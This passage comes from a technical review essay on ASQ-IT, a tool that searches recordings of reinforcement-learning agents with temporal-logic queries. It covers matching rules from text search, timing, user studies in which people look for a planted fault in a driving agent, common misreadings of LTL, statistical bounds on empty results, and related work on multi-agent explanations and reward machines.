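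The effect of a minimum clip length depends on whether a program applies it during or after the search. If the program checks length only afterwards, a minimum of four frames removes both 3–5 and 8–10 and leaves no results, although 2–5 and 7–10 are long enough. If the query includes the minimum, written as X X X true, the search finds those two clips. Including a minimum also improves the results of the other queries. With a minimum of three frames, G ¬B returns clip 5–7 as a whole, and F L3 returns 3–5 and 8–10 instead of the single frames 5 and 10. A query with every menu left blank would cut the recording into consecutive blocks of the minimum length.

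The same applies to the upper limit. If the program discarded the first zig-zag in the weaving example after the search because it was too long, the second would still be missing, even if it were short enough. Putting the limit into the query avoids this, but the automaton then has to count frames, which can multiply its number of states by roughly the limit.

Neither limit really solves the lead-up problem. It would be simpler to leave the search as it is and show a few extra frames on either side of each match, much as HIGHLIGHTS shows the frames around an important state. The program would have to mark where the match begins and ends, because a user who asked for a start in Lane 1 might see a video that starts in Lane 2.

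### How long it takes

Amitai and colleagues timed three parts of the system on ten queries of varying complexity.

| Part | Mean time | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the formula into a DFA | 1.155 s | ± 0.153 s |
| Searching the recordings | 0.191 s | ± 0.121 s |
| Generating the videos | 0.391 s | ± 0.046 s |

The three times add up to about 1.7 seconds, short enough for a user to try one query after another. Amitai and colleagues call the search time negligible compared with the rest. It is 11% of the total, but its share would rise with a larger library, because the search reads every frame while translation depends only on the query. With ten times as many frames, the search would take about 1.9 seconds and become the slowest part.

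Translation takes two thirds of the time, and it is the easiest part to speed up. Spot translated much longer formulas in a median of a hundredth of a second, so it would probably be faster than MONA here, although the two timings come from different machines and queries. The program can also keep the DFA, so a user who repeats a query shouldn't have to wait for translation again.

### The same problem in text search

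A recording is a string whose letters are sets of predicates, and programmers have searched strings with automata for more than fifty years. Thompson's 1968 algorithm reports each point in a text where a match ends, as the forward pass does for a recording. According to *RE#* (2024), a paper on a newer search engine, Thompson described the algorithm as repeatedly taking the derivative of a regular expression with respect to the text. The derivative is the condition that the rest of the text must satisfy after one letter has been read, so it corresponds to progression for LTLf formulas. Variants of the algorithm are at the core of Rust's standard regular-expression engine and of RE2, an open-source library that Cox announced in *Regular Expression Article #3* (2010).

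These engines also find the start of a match by reading backwards. *Regex engine internals as a library* describes how the Rust engine does this with two DFAs. One scans forward to find the end of a match, and the other, built from the reversed expression, scans back from there to find the start. ASQ-IT's two passes apply this standard technique to a new kind of string.

The engines differ from ASQ-IT in which match they prefer. The POSIX standard prescribes a widespread rule called "leftmost-longest", which selects the earliest possible start and, from there, the latest possible end. Comments in the code of RE2 (2018) describe an option to use the match that ends first, "not necessarily the best one". When RE2 runs backwards, it looks for the leftmost point, whereas ASQ-IT stops at the first start it finds.

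Clarke and Cormack (1995), in *On the use of Regular Expressions for Searching Text*, argued that leftmost-longest is the wrong rule for structured text. In their example, a search of *Macbeth* for speeches by witches returns one match, which runs from the first witch's speech to the end of the last speech in the file. On the log, a search for "from Lane 1 to Lane 3" similarly returns the single clip 1–10, which includes both crossings and the return trip. The rule's matches also depend on what comes later. If the recording had stopped at frame 5, the same search would have returned 1–5.

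They proposed returning every match that contains no shorter match. These matches can overlap, but no two can start at the same frame, since one would then contain the other. A recording of n frames therefore has at most n such matches. Before ASQ-IT applies its length limits, every clip it finds is one of them, because it chooses the earliest possible end and the latest possible start.

Clarke and Cormack's algorithm finds all of them in one forward pass. For each state of the automaton, it stores only the latest start frame from which a run could have reached that state. When an accepting state has a stored frame u, the algorithm outputs the clip from u to the current frame and discards every start at or before u. On the log, the stored frame for q1 is 1, 2 and then 3 as the agent drives in Lane 1, and it stays 3 during frame 4. At frame 5, this stored frame moves to q2, and the algorithm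 outputs 3–5. On the nine-frame weaving example, it would return both zig-zags, because it discards starts up to frame 1 when it outputs 1–5 and keeps the start at frame 5. ASQ-IT could replace its two passes with this method and lose nothing, although users would sometimes see the same frames in two clips.

The table compares the rules on the log, without limits on length.

| Rule | "From Lane 1 to Lane 3" | "Never behind a car" |
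|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 3–5, 8–10 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, as single frames |
| Clarke and Cormack | 3–5, 8–10 | the same six frames |
| Leftmost-longest | 1–10 | 1, 5–7, 9–10 |
| Earliest end, earliest start | 1–5, 7–10 | the same six frames |
| Every match | eight clips | ten clips |

None of the rules suits both queries. Leftmost-longest works best for behaviour that lasts and worst for crossings. "Earliest end, earliest start" would require a small change to ASQ-IT, so that the backward pass continues to the last restart and keeps the earliest start it finds. This would restore the time in Lane 1 before each crossing, but it could also add earlier trips out of Lane 1 and back.

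Leftmost-longest matching can also be slow when a program has to find all the matches rather than only the first. iev.ee's *the quadratic problem nobody fixed*, by a developer of RE#, explains this with the pattern ".*a|b", which matches any stretch ending in "a", or a single "b". On a text of n b's, the engine reads to the end looking for an "a", finds none, reports one "b", and starts again at the next letter. It reads n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … letters in all. Searching a recording for "a clip that ends in Lane 3, or a single frame in Lane 1" would cause the same problem if the agent never left Lane 1.

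Restarts take little time in ASQ-IT because it stops at the earliest end of a match instead of reading ahead for a longer one. According to iev.ee, engines that report the earliest match stay linear for this reason, but return different results. RE# now has a mode that finds all leftmost-longest matches in linear time. One pass from the end of the text marks where matches can begin, and a forward pass then follows all the candidates together. On a difficult text of 50,000 characters, this mode cut the time from 1.8 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds, but on ordinary text it was three to nine times slower than the normal mode. A tool for searching recordings could use the same approach to return long stretches such as 5–7.

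Regular expressions can also be used to locate the parts of a match, for instance the frames in which the agent was changing lanes. *Product-Linear POSIX Parsing* (Uezato, 2026) gives the first algorithm that finds these parts under the POSIX rules in time proportional to the length of the expression times the length of the text. It too scans the text backwards. ASQ-IT doesn't mark such parts in its clips, so the viewer has to spot the moment that satisfied the constraint.

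### Listing or counting every match

A program can also find all eight matches for "from Lane 1 to Lane 3". If the backward pass from frame 5 continues to frame 1, q0 is in Q′ after frames 3, 2 and 1, which gives the three matches that end at frame 5. A backward pass from frame 10 gives five more. But going back to frame 1 from every possible end frame takes quadratic time, even when there are few matches.

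Database researchers have studied how to avoid this in their work on document spanners. A span is a stretch of a document, given by its start and end, and a spanner is a function that extracts spans from documents, for example all the names with their telephone numbers. The number of results can be quadratic in the length of the document or larger, so no algorithm can write them all out in linear time. *Constant delay algorithms for regular document spanners* (Florenzano, Riveros and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the work into two phases. The first takes time proportional to the size of the automaton times the length of the document. The second outputs the results one by one without repetition, with a constant delay between them, however long the document is. A user who wants ten clips waits only for the first phase and ten outputs, even if there are 40,000 matches.

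Their algorithm needs a deterministic automaton, and converting a nondeterministic one can make the preparation exponential in the automaton's size. *Constant-Delay Enumeration for Nondeterministic Document Spanners* (2020) gives an algorithm that works directly on the nondeterministic automaton and is polynomial in its size. It computes in advance which parts of the document it can skip because no span begins or ends there. That would suit a recording in which the agent drives for long periods without doing anything the user asked about.

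Florenzano and colleagues show that, for deterministic automata of their kind, counting the matches without listing them takes no more time than the first phase. For a clip query, a program can start a new run of the DFA at every frame and store only the number of runs in each state. On the log, q1 has one run after frame 1, two after frame 2 and three after frames 3 and 4. The run that starts at frame 4 goes to the sink because the agent is in Lane 2. At frame 5 all three runs move to q2, giving three matches. Frames 7 and 8 add two more runs, and at frame 10 all five are in q2, giving five more matches and a total of eight. With a nondeterministic automaton, several runs can correspond to the same clip, so this method would count some clips more than once. Florenzano and colleagues prove that an efficient method for the nondeterministic case is unlikely to exist.

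The count of eight is exact but is a poor measure of the agent's behaviour, since the agent crossed the road only twice. A longer stay in Lane 1 would raise the count without changing the number of crossings. For a viewer, the order of the clips probably matters more than a complete list. ASQ-IT randomly picks up to four of the clips it has found and offers to load more. *Ranked MSO-enumeration over compressed words* (2026) points out that earlier enumeration algorithms list results in an order the user can't control. Its own algorithm lists them in a specified order, still with linear preparation and constant delay. It handles queries in monadic second-order logic, which can express everything that LTLf can.

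## Whether people can ask useful questions

A fast search is useful only if people can choose a query that fits their question and understand the clips it returns. Two user studies of ASQ-IT tested this on the highway simulator. In the first, lay people answered questions about queries. In the second, graduate students used queries to look for a fault in an agent.

### Lay people and the menus

Amitai and colleagues recruited forty people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and offered a bonus for each correct answer. The participants spent about ten minutes on training, which included quizzes they had to pass to continue, and could then try the interface for as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who finished far faster than the rest, using a cut-off of about ten minutes for the whole study, roughly the length of the training alone.

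The test had six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. In two of them, participants saw a clip and chose the query that could have produced it. In another two they read a description and chose the matching query, and in the last two they read a query and chose the matching description. On every question, participants did better than the 25% expected from guessing (p < 0.03), and on four of the six about 90% answered correctly. The 90% is more impressive than the significance result, because with 38 participants, about 40% correct is enough to be statistically significant.

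Amitai and colleagues conclude that people without training in logic can express behaviour through queries. However, participants only had to recognise the right query among four, which is easier than turning a vague curiosity about the agent into a query.

Two mistakes accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants mixed up positions, for example by taking "behind" to mean that another car was behind the agent. A longer menu label, such as "behind another car", might prevent this. Others ignored the constraint. In one question, all four queries were plausible given the clip's first and last frames, so anyone who ignored the constraint had to guess. Ignoring the constraint is the more worrying mistake, because no other part of a query concerns the frames in between. Users who ignore it can still find clips by how they begin and end, but they lose most of what temporal logic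 adds.

Practice seems to have helped. Some participants failed simple questions about constraints and then answered harder ones correctly. One found the instructions "quite hard to understand" and learned more from the test questions.

Participants also rated the system on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Their ratings were significantly above neutral on three of the four items about effectiveness. Amitai and colleagues call the fourth result "marginally significant" but report p = 0.59, which is no evidence of a difference. The figure may be a misprint for 0.059.

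Amitai and colleagues describe the efficiency ratings as neutral, which is slightly generous. The medians of the five items lay between 3 and 4, and two items differed significantly from 4 (p = 0.04 and 0.02), presumably in the unfavourable direction. In their preprint, they had described the result more positively, as an increase in efficiency with use. Participants did say that the system became easier over time.

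### Finding a planted fault

For the second study, Amitai and colleagues recruited thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks situations by how much the agent's choice of action matters.

The researchers built each faulty agent from two policies. Policy A drives normally until a trigger event occurs, and then policy B takes over. In one agent, policy B prefers the top lane. In the other, it tries to hit other cars, and the trigger is the agent being in Lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The combined agent's actions depend on both the current state and whether the trigger has already occurred in the episode, so the agent does not fit the simple definition of a policy as a function of the current state. A clip that begins after the switch shows the faulty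 behaviour but not the event that triggered it.

Each participant had three tasks:

- Elimination: use the tool to choose the first agent's trigger from four options.
- Hypothesis generation: watch two clips of the colliding agent and suggest what might trigger the collisions.
- Verification: use the tool to test these suggestions, then give one final answer.

Answers scored 0 if they were unrelated to the trigger, 1 if they were partly correct (such as just "Lane 2"), 2 if they named the exact trigger among several hypotheses, and 3 if they named only the exact trigger. The final answer had to be a single hypothesis, so it could not score 2.

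| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before verification | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact final answers | 4 | 1 |
| Score rose during verification | 4 | 1 |
| Score fell during verification | 0 | 3 |
| Mean number of clips watched in verification | 30 | 47 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, including in the success scores, but the final answers alone cannot support this. A two-sided Fisher's exact test comparing 4 successes out of 8 with 1 out of 5 gives a p-value of about 0.56. If the choice of tool made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. If the true success rates were 50% and 20%, a study would need about forty people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

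The changes in score look better for ASQ-IT. Its group gained 0.88 points on average during verification, while the HIGHLIGHTS group lost 0.6. Shuffling the thirteen changes between the groups at random produces a gap this large only about 5% of the time. But one HIGHLIGHTS participant has 3 points for a pair of hypotheses that should earn 2, and correcting this raises the 5% to about 9%. The ASQ-IT group also started a point lower, so it had more room to improve. And anyone who started with 2 points had to move up or down, because a final answer could not score 2.

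The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead. Four of its five members thought of the exact trigger after watching the two clips, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The difference may be due to chance. Amitai and colleagues also suggest that the tools may have influenced what people thought of. The HIGHLIGHTS group stayed close to the kinds of trigger listed in the elimination task, whereas three ASQ-IT users proposed others, such as the agent's speed or its regret about an earlier action. These broader ideas were a disadvantage in this experiment because the trigger resembled the listed ones, but they might be needed with a real fault.

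### What the participants did with the tools

The observations of how people worked are more persuasive than the scores. One ASQ-IT user began the elimination task by searching for the first option, "Lane 3 and below another car", and saw nothing odd in eight clips. The user then added Lane 1 as the end state, hoping to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The experimenter had to explain that a search returns only clips that match the query, so it cannot show the agent failing to do what the query describes. The user had treated the query as an instruction to the agent, a misunderstanding that the first study's questions could not have revealed.

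The same user later tested hypotheses well. The user guessed that the trigger was "Lane 2 and above", searched for it, and saw the agent lose control. The user then searched for "above" with no lane to find out whether the lane mattered. Most of the clips were in Lane 2, so the user added other start and end lanes. Another search ruled out Lane 2 alone as the trigger. After seven queries and 28 clips, the user's final answer was the exact trigger.

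HIGHLIGHTS users could not look for such counterexamples. In the elimination task, most matched each clip to one of the listed triggers, and all based their answers mainly on which trigger they had seen most often. During verification, three rejected the exact trigger in favour of a more general answer that was only partly correct. One said that "watching the same behavior again and again" would not help. Users had forty clips available, so the two who watched 59 and 108 must have replayed some.

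Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their hypotheses, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. However, one ASQ-IT user became more confident in a partial answer, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. Another identified the exact trigger at some point but submitted a different answer.

The task also suited ASQ-IT unusually well. The trigger was a lane plus a position, which users could enter exactly with the two start-state menus. Those menus allow only 25 combinations, counting blanks, and few real faults are likely to match them so closely. HIGHLIGHTS was also at a disadvantage because it tended to pick moments close to a crash, and its users complained that the clips did not always include what led up to those moments. Starting the clips a few seconds earlier might have narrowed the gap between the tools.

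Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their study had a small sample, used only one simulator and one task, and recruited graduate students instead of lay people. The first author interviewed every participant. The researchers argue that any influence from this applied equally to both groups, but that isn't certain, because the interviewer had helped to build one of the two tools and gave explanations during the sessions. They also accept that a static summary may work better when someone only wants a general impression of an agent. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and then using ASQ-IT for more specific questions, which fits the results of both groups quite well.

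### How people misread temporal logic

Research on how people read and write formulas suggests that ASQ-IT's designers were right to hide formulas from users. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 answers from students and researchers. The tasks were to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula, to describe a formula in English, and to write a formula for an English sentence. The first three groups below answered questions about LTLf, and the beginners answered questions about ordinary LTL.

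| Group | Wrong when matching traces | Wrong when describing | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of LTLf, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, first survey | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, second survey | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The order of difficulty is the same in every row of the table, with people best at judging a given trace and worst at writing a formula. This favours a tool that writes the formula for its users and then lets them judge clips. The table does not show that students know more than experts, because the groups had different sets of questions and many of the researchers had only fifteen minutes.

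Many of the mistakes would change what a search returns. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires a last red step but allows any number of earlier ones. If "in Lane 2" replaces "red", the whole ten-frame log satisfies this formula, although the agent is in Lane 2 in frames 4, 6 and 9. A correct version is ¬L2 U (L2 ∧ X_w G ¬L2), which also rules out earlier visits and allows the visit to be in the last frame.

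Another formula from the survey is G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). Seven answers described it as a pattern that a trace with red in it could follow. No finite trace containing red can satisfy it, because each red step requires a second red step two steps later. Traces without red satisfy it vacuously. Someone who used it to search for an agent that keeps leaving Lane 3 and coming back would get only clips in which the agent is never in Lane 3.

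People who practise on their own make similar mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that sets multiple-choice questions with wrong options based on known misconceptions. About 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, and 23% of the answers were wrong. The most common misconception, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume an "always" that the formula does not contain. For example, a user who wants clips in which the agent is never behind a car might write ¬B instead of G ¬B. The shorter formula restricts only the first frame, so it matches 22 of the log's 45 clips instead of four.

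Some people also misread "until", expecting x in x U y to become false at the moment y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reading with the standard one. The definition printed in the ASQ-IT papers is wrong in the opposite direction.

Researchers also make mistakes like these. Lequen and colleagues call LTLf "formal yet intuitive" and more readable for people than reward functions. One of their examples penalises an agent for spending two steps in a row next to a cliff. They print the rule as G(¬safe ∧ X ¬safe), but the intended rule is G ¬(¬safe ∧ X ¬safe), which adds the missing negation. As printed, the rule requires the agent to be next to a cliff at every step and to have another step after the last one, so no finite trace can satisfy it. LTLf may still be easier to read than a reward function, but this example does not support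 calling it intuitive.

### Judging a rule is harder than judging a clip

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a more demanding use of formulas. They used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the operators of LTL. The 62 participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

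Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. They were biased towards calling specifications valid, and when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people.

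Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, a comparison that matters for any tool that explains queries in words. Participants preferred the English, but the study found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. Participants had to think about every plan that a specification permits, and translating the specification into English does not reduce the number of plans.

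A person watching clips has an easier job, because each clip is a single run. Siu and colleagues found higher accuracy when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), an earlier survey of misconceptions about LTL in which people judged individual traces. The comparison is rough, because those participants had some training in logic and chose between two options instead of three, but it agrees with the low error rates for matching in the table above.

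A viewer who generalises from clips takes on the harder job. After seeing four clips of the agent braking behind a slow car, for example, they may conclude without enough evidence that it always brakes. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment in which examples led people into this kind of error. The 55 participants judged whether a specification guaranteed a win, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group had to support their answer with examples they had made themselves, either three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". A second group did the same while a program checked that each run met the specification. A control group made no examples.

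Average accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing, and making examples did not significantly improve it. The two groups that made examples scored 66% and 67%, and the control group scored 62%, though the first two took about twice as long. When the runs were not checked, 34% did not meet the specification. Runs that met it could still mislead participants. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by correctly made examples more often than right answers were. The participants who made these examples but answered wrongly had found winning runs that the specification permits and missed the losing ones.

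One participant had a better method, which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, or having software present them automatically. The ASQ-IT user who looked for the fault outside Lane 2 had the same idea, but the menus have no option for "not in Lane 2", so the user had to leave the lane blank or try the other lanes one at a time. The "not in" option that participants requested would therefore help them look for counterexamples.

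### Asking in plain language

If people could type a sentence, they could ask for "not in Lane 2", or for several constraints at once, without more menus. Amitai and colleagues plan to use large language models for this, though they worry about losing the limits that menus set. They also cite research in which making people stop and think reduced their over-reliance on AI. Menus make users decide how a clip should begin and end, and a text box would remove that step.

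Programs that translate natural language into temporal logic existed before ASQ-IT's journal version appeared. NL2LTL, by Fuggitti and Chakraborti, is a Python package for translating into LTL. nl2spec (2023) uses large language models and involves the user in the translation. Greenman and colleagues point out that no work on such translators studies how people misunderstand the logic.

A translator's accuracy on test sentences would only partly show whether people can ask useful questions. Such a test usually compares the translator's formula with a reference formula, which assumes that the sentence has one correct meaning. Many requests from ASQ-IT's pilot studies had no single correct meaning, so a language model's translation would be a guess at what the user meant.

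If a search uses the wrong reading of "from Lane 1 to Lane 3 while staying behind a car", the user is more likely to notice a wrong clip than a missing one. On the ten-frame log, the search finds nothing under the stricter reading and clip 3–5 under the other. A user who gets the clip can see the open road in its last frame and reject it. A user who gets nothing may conclude that the agent never makes this move, with no sign that another reading would have found it.

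The program could show the user an English version of its formula, but this would be of limited help. Prasad and colleagues wrote software that turns formulas into English for their tutor, using set phrases for common patterns and translating other formulas operator by operator. For F(n → G z) it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they admit is confusing. A language model could write a smoother sentence, but that sentence can be as ambiguous as the one the user typed. The experiment by Siu and colleagues also suggests that people may prefer the English version without judging the rule any more accurately.

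People are best at judging individual traces, so showing them a clip is probably a better way to check. If a translator produces two candidate formulas, φ and ψ, the existing search can look for clips that satisfy exactly one of them, using the query (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). For the two readings of "staying behind a car", it would return clip 3–5, and the program could ask whether the user wants clips like this. If the complete library contains no such clip, the two formulas match the same clips and the user doesn't have to choose.

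## Questions that recordings cannot settle

One ASQ-IT participant hoped to see the agent fail on its way to Lane 1, and had to learn that a search returns only clips that match the query. Amitai and colleagues report that the participant later searched for clips that start with the agent in Lane 4, below another car, and remarked that the agent moved to Lane 1 "always in 12 videos". If that query still specified Lane 1 as the end state, it could only return clips that end there, so the twelve clips are evidence about the agent only if the query left the end state open.

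### Whether and how often

A clip shows that a behaviour occurred at least once. To find out how often it occurs, a user also has to count the times it could have occurred but did not.

On the ten-frame log, the agent is behind a car in Lane 1 on two occasions, in frames 2–3 and in frame 8, and it soon reaches Lane 3 both times. A search for drives that start this way and end in Lane 3 returns two clips. It would return the same two if the recording went on to show fifty occasions on which the agent stayed behind the car. Two other queries provide the missing numbers:

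- ¬(L1 ∧ B) ∧ X(L1 ∧ B) finds the moments at which such an occasion begins. On the log, it returns 1–2 and 7–8.
- L1 ∧ B ∧ G ¬L3, with a minimum length of ten frames, finds stretches in which the agent starts behind a car in Lane 1 and does not reach Lane 3 in the next nine frames.

ASQ-IT's search could process both formulas, but its menus offer neither.

Some faults lie only in how often an agent does something. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. Playing the song once is fine, so no single clip would show the fault. *BXRL* proposes describing a behaviour by a measure m(π), a number that increases with how strongly the policy π shows the behaviour. For tailgating, the measure is the average of 1 − π(slower | o) over a fixed set of situations o with a car close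 ahead, where π(slower | o) is the probability that the agent slows down. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four such situations, the measure is 0.5.

Calculating the measure requires no new episodes, but it requires the policy's action probabilities, which ASQ-IT never uses. Someone also has to choose the situations used to calculate it. Rachum and colleagues point out that a measure of overtaking based on situations where the agent is 20 metres behind a car could give a misleadingly low value to a policy that prefers to pull out at 10 metres.

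### When nothing matches

An empty result is harder to interpret than a clip. The formula may be impossible to satisfy, or the situation it describes may never have arisen. The agent may have been in the situation and always done something else, or it may do what the user asked about so rarely that it does not appear in the recordings.

When a query finds no matches, a program can check whether the formula is impossible to satisfy by looking for a path to an accepting state in the query's automaton. It can check whether the situation arose by searching for the start condition alone. No search of the recordings can distinguish behaviour that never happens from behaviour that rarely happens, but the number of episodes searched limits how common the behaviour can be.

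Suppose that the behaviour occurs in a proportion p of all episodes. The probability that N independent episodes all lack it is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If none of 1,000 full-length highway episodes contains a match, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is one episode in 333, or about one every 3.7 hours of driving.

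N has to be the number of episodes, not clips or frames, because the frames of one episode depend on each other. It should include only episodes in which the situation arose. Suppose a user wants to know whether the agent ever brakes for a car that cuts in, and a car cuts in during only 20 of the 1,000 episodes. If the agent never brakes in those 20, it could still brake in up to 14% of such episodes. The same calculation applies to "always in 12 videos". Even if the 12 clips came from independent episodes and the query left the end open, the agent could do something else up to 22% of the time. The bound only covers conditions like those in the recordings, so it doesn't apply to heavier traffic.

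### Exact probabilities from a model

Someone who knows the environment's transition probabilities can calculate the rate instead of estimating it. Once the policy determines the agent's actions, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability. *COOL-MC* (2026) explains that this chain contains the probabilities of all outcomes.

For example, suppose that at each step behind a slow car, an agent crashes with probability 0.01, overtakes safely with probability 0.04 and otherwise stays behind the car. The probability x that it eventually crashes satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.95x, so x = 0.2. Probabilistic model checkers do such calculations for large chains. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses one called Storm, which can compute P(F collision) as well as check whether it equals 1.

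Nobody has a list of these probabilities for a driving simulator, which has an enormous number of possible states. The alternative is to estimate a much smaller model from simulated runs.

### Asking what a team of agents can do

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, built such models for teams of agents. Their user sees a summary of one possible run and asks why the team doesn't do things differently, for example why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. The query is a list of tasks in order, each with the robots that should complete it. Other tasks can happen at any time. The program then works as follows:

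1. It runs the trained policy and builds an abstract model from the samples. A state of the model records only which robots have completed which tasks, and the transition probabilities are the observed frequencies.
2. It translates the query into PCTL\*, a logic that puts bounds on the probability of temporal formulas. For three tasks, the formula is P>0 [F(τ₁ ∧ F(τ₂ ∧ F τ₃))], which means that the tasks have a non-zero probability of happening in this order.
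3. A model checker, PRISM, looks for a path through the model that fits. If there is one, the answer is yes.
4. If there is none, the program collects more samples. It scores each state by how many of the requested tasks the team has completed on the way there, and starts new runs from the states with the highest scores. Among equal scores, it prefers states with fewer samples.
5. It checks the enlarged model. If there is still no path, it explains why.

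Suppose a user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue a victim, and then robots II and III to fight the fire. The first task fails. The program takes the model states in which robots have just removed the obstacle and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find a minimal Boolean formula that separates them from all other states. According to this formula, robots II and III have already fought the fire in those states. The program tells the user that the fire must be fought first, moves that task to the front of the query and checks again. Now the rescue fails because robot I needs help from robot III. The user is given this reason too, and the query becomes feasible once robot III is added to the rescue.

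Boggess and colleagues tested the program on four kinds of simulated environment with two to nine agents. The models had between 28 and 1,089 states. Feasible queries took 0.8 to 24 seconds, and infeasible ones took 2 to 127 seconds.

They also ran a study with 88 people, who saw a plan that the robots could carry out, an infeasible alternative and an explanation of why the alternative failed. The participants then judged whether a third plan was feasible. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and only 0.6 with those of an adapted earlier method. But the earlier method explained only the first failure and could miss that a task needed two robots. In the published example, the question was impossible to answer without the missing explanation. Random choice among the three options (yes, no and not sure) would have given about 1.3 correct answers, so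 the incomplete explanations probably misled people or left them unsure. The study shows that people can apply the extra facts when they have them, but it does not show that they understand the policy.

The paper's proof that "yes" means the policy can carry out the request has a gap. The proof shows that every transition in the model comes from an observed one, but this does not guarantee that the whole path is possible. Suppose the team completes tasks A, B, C and D in one run, and B, A, C and E in another, with the same robots doing each task. After C, both runs are in the same abstract state, so the model contains the path A, B, C, E. But whether the team continues with D or E may depend on something the model omits, such as where the robots are standing, in which case the policy may never produce this sequence. An LTLf search would avoid the problem, because it has to find the whole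 sequence in a single run.

A "no" answer is also uncertain. Boggess and colleagues argue that it is correct with high probability if the program collects enough samples, but their experiments used only ten extra runs of up to 50 steps. Even if all ten started from the same state, ten failures would rule out only success rates above about 26%. The explanations use the phrase "must be completed before", which sounds more definite but describes only the order of tasks in the samples. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may have learned to deal with the fire first.

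The later paper *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) includes some of this uncertainty in its explanations. Each robot now has its own policy and sees only what is nearby, and there is no common clock, so it can be unclear which of two robots finished first. When the order is unclear, the explanation uses "may", as in "task B may need to be completed". In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with these explanations than with a baseline that left out the uncertain conditions. But for four warehouse robots with nineteen tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanation were uncertain, so it gave the user very little information.

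### Training a policy that acts otherwise

A user who learns that an agent never does something may want to see what would happen if it did. Researchers have answered such questions with counterfactual policies, which meet a request while departing as little as possible from the original policy. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, by Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), looks for the smallest change that would raise or lower an agent's total reward to a chosen level. Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing the reward with a measure of behaviour, for instance to find the smallest change that would reduce dangerous driving from 0.7 to 0.1, but have not implemented this. According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), the method in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, makes minimal changes so that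 the agent reaches desirable states with high probability.

Lequen and colleagues let the user make the request in LTLf. They define the distance between two policies as the number of states in which their actions differ, and look for the closest policies that satisfy the user's formulas. Their definition requires the formulas to be true from every starting state, which is too strict because no policy can satisfy G safe from an unsafe cell. In their experiments, the agent always starts in the same place.

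#### Reward machines

Training an agent on a formula requires converting the formula into rewards. An ordinary reward function has no memory, so it can reward the agent for being in Lane 3 but not for being in Lane 3 after visiting Lane 1. A reward machine solves this by attaching rewards to the transitions of a finite automaton. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) credits the idea to Icarte and colleagues and says it is meant for tasks in which rewards are rare and depend on doing things in a certain order.

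A machine with three states is enough for F(L1 ∧ F L3), "Lane 1 and later Lane 3". It waits for Lane 1, then for Lane 3, and gives a reward of 1 when Lane 3 occurs. On the ten-frame log, it gives this reward at frame 5 and no reward afterwards.

Lequen and colleagues build one such machine from the DFA of each formula. For a co-safety formula, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the DFA reaches an accepting state, and for a safety formula, it receives −1 when the DFA reaches the sink. After either event, no later step can change whether the formula holds, so the reward never has to be reversed. This is why the method accepts only these two kinds of formula.

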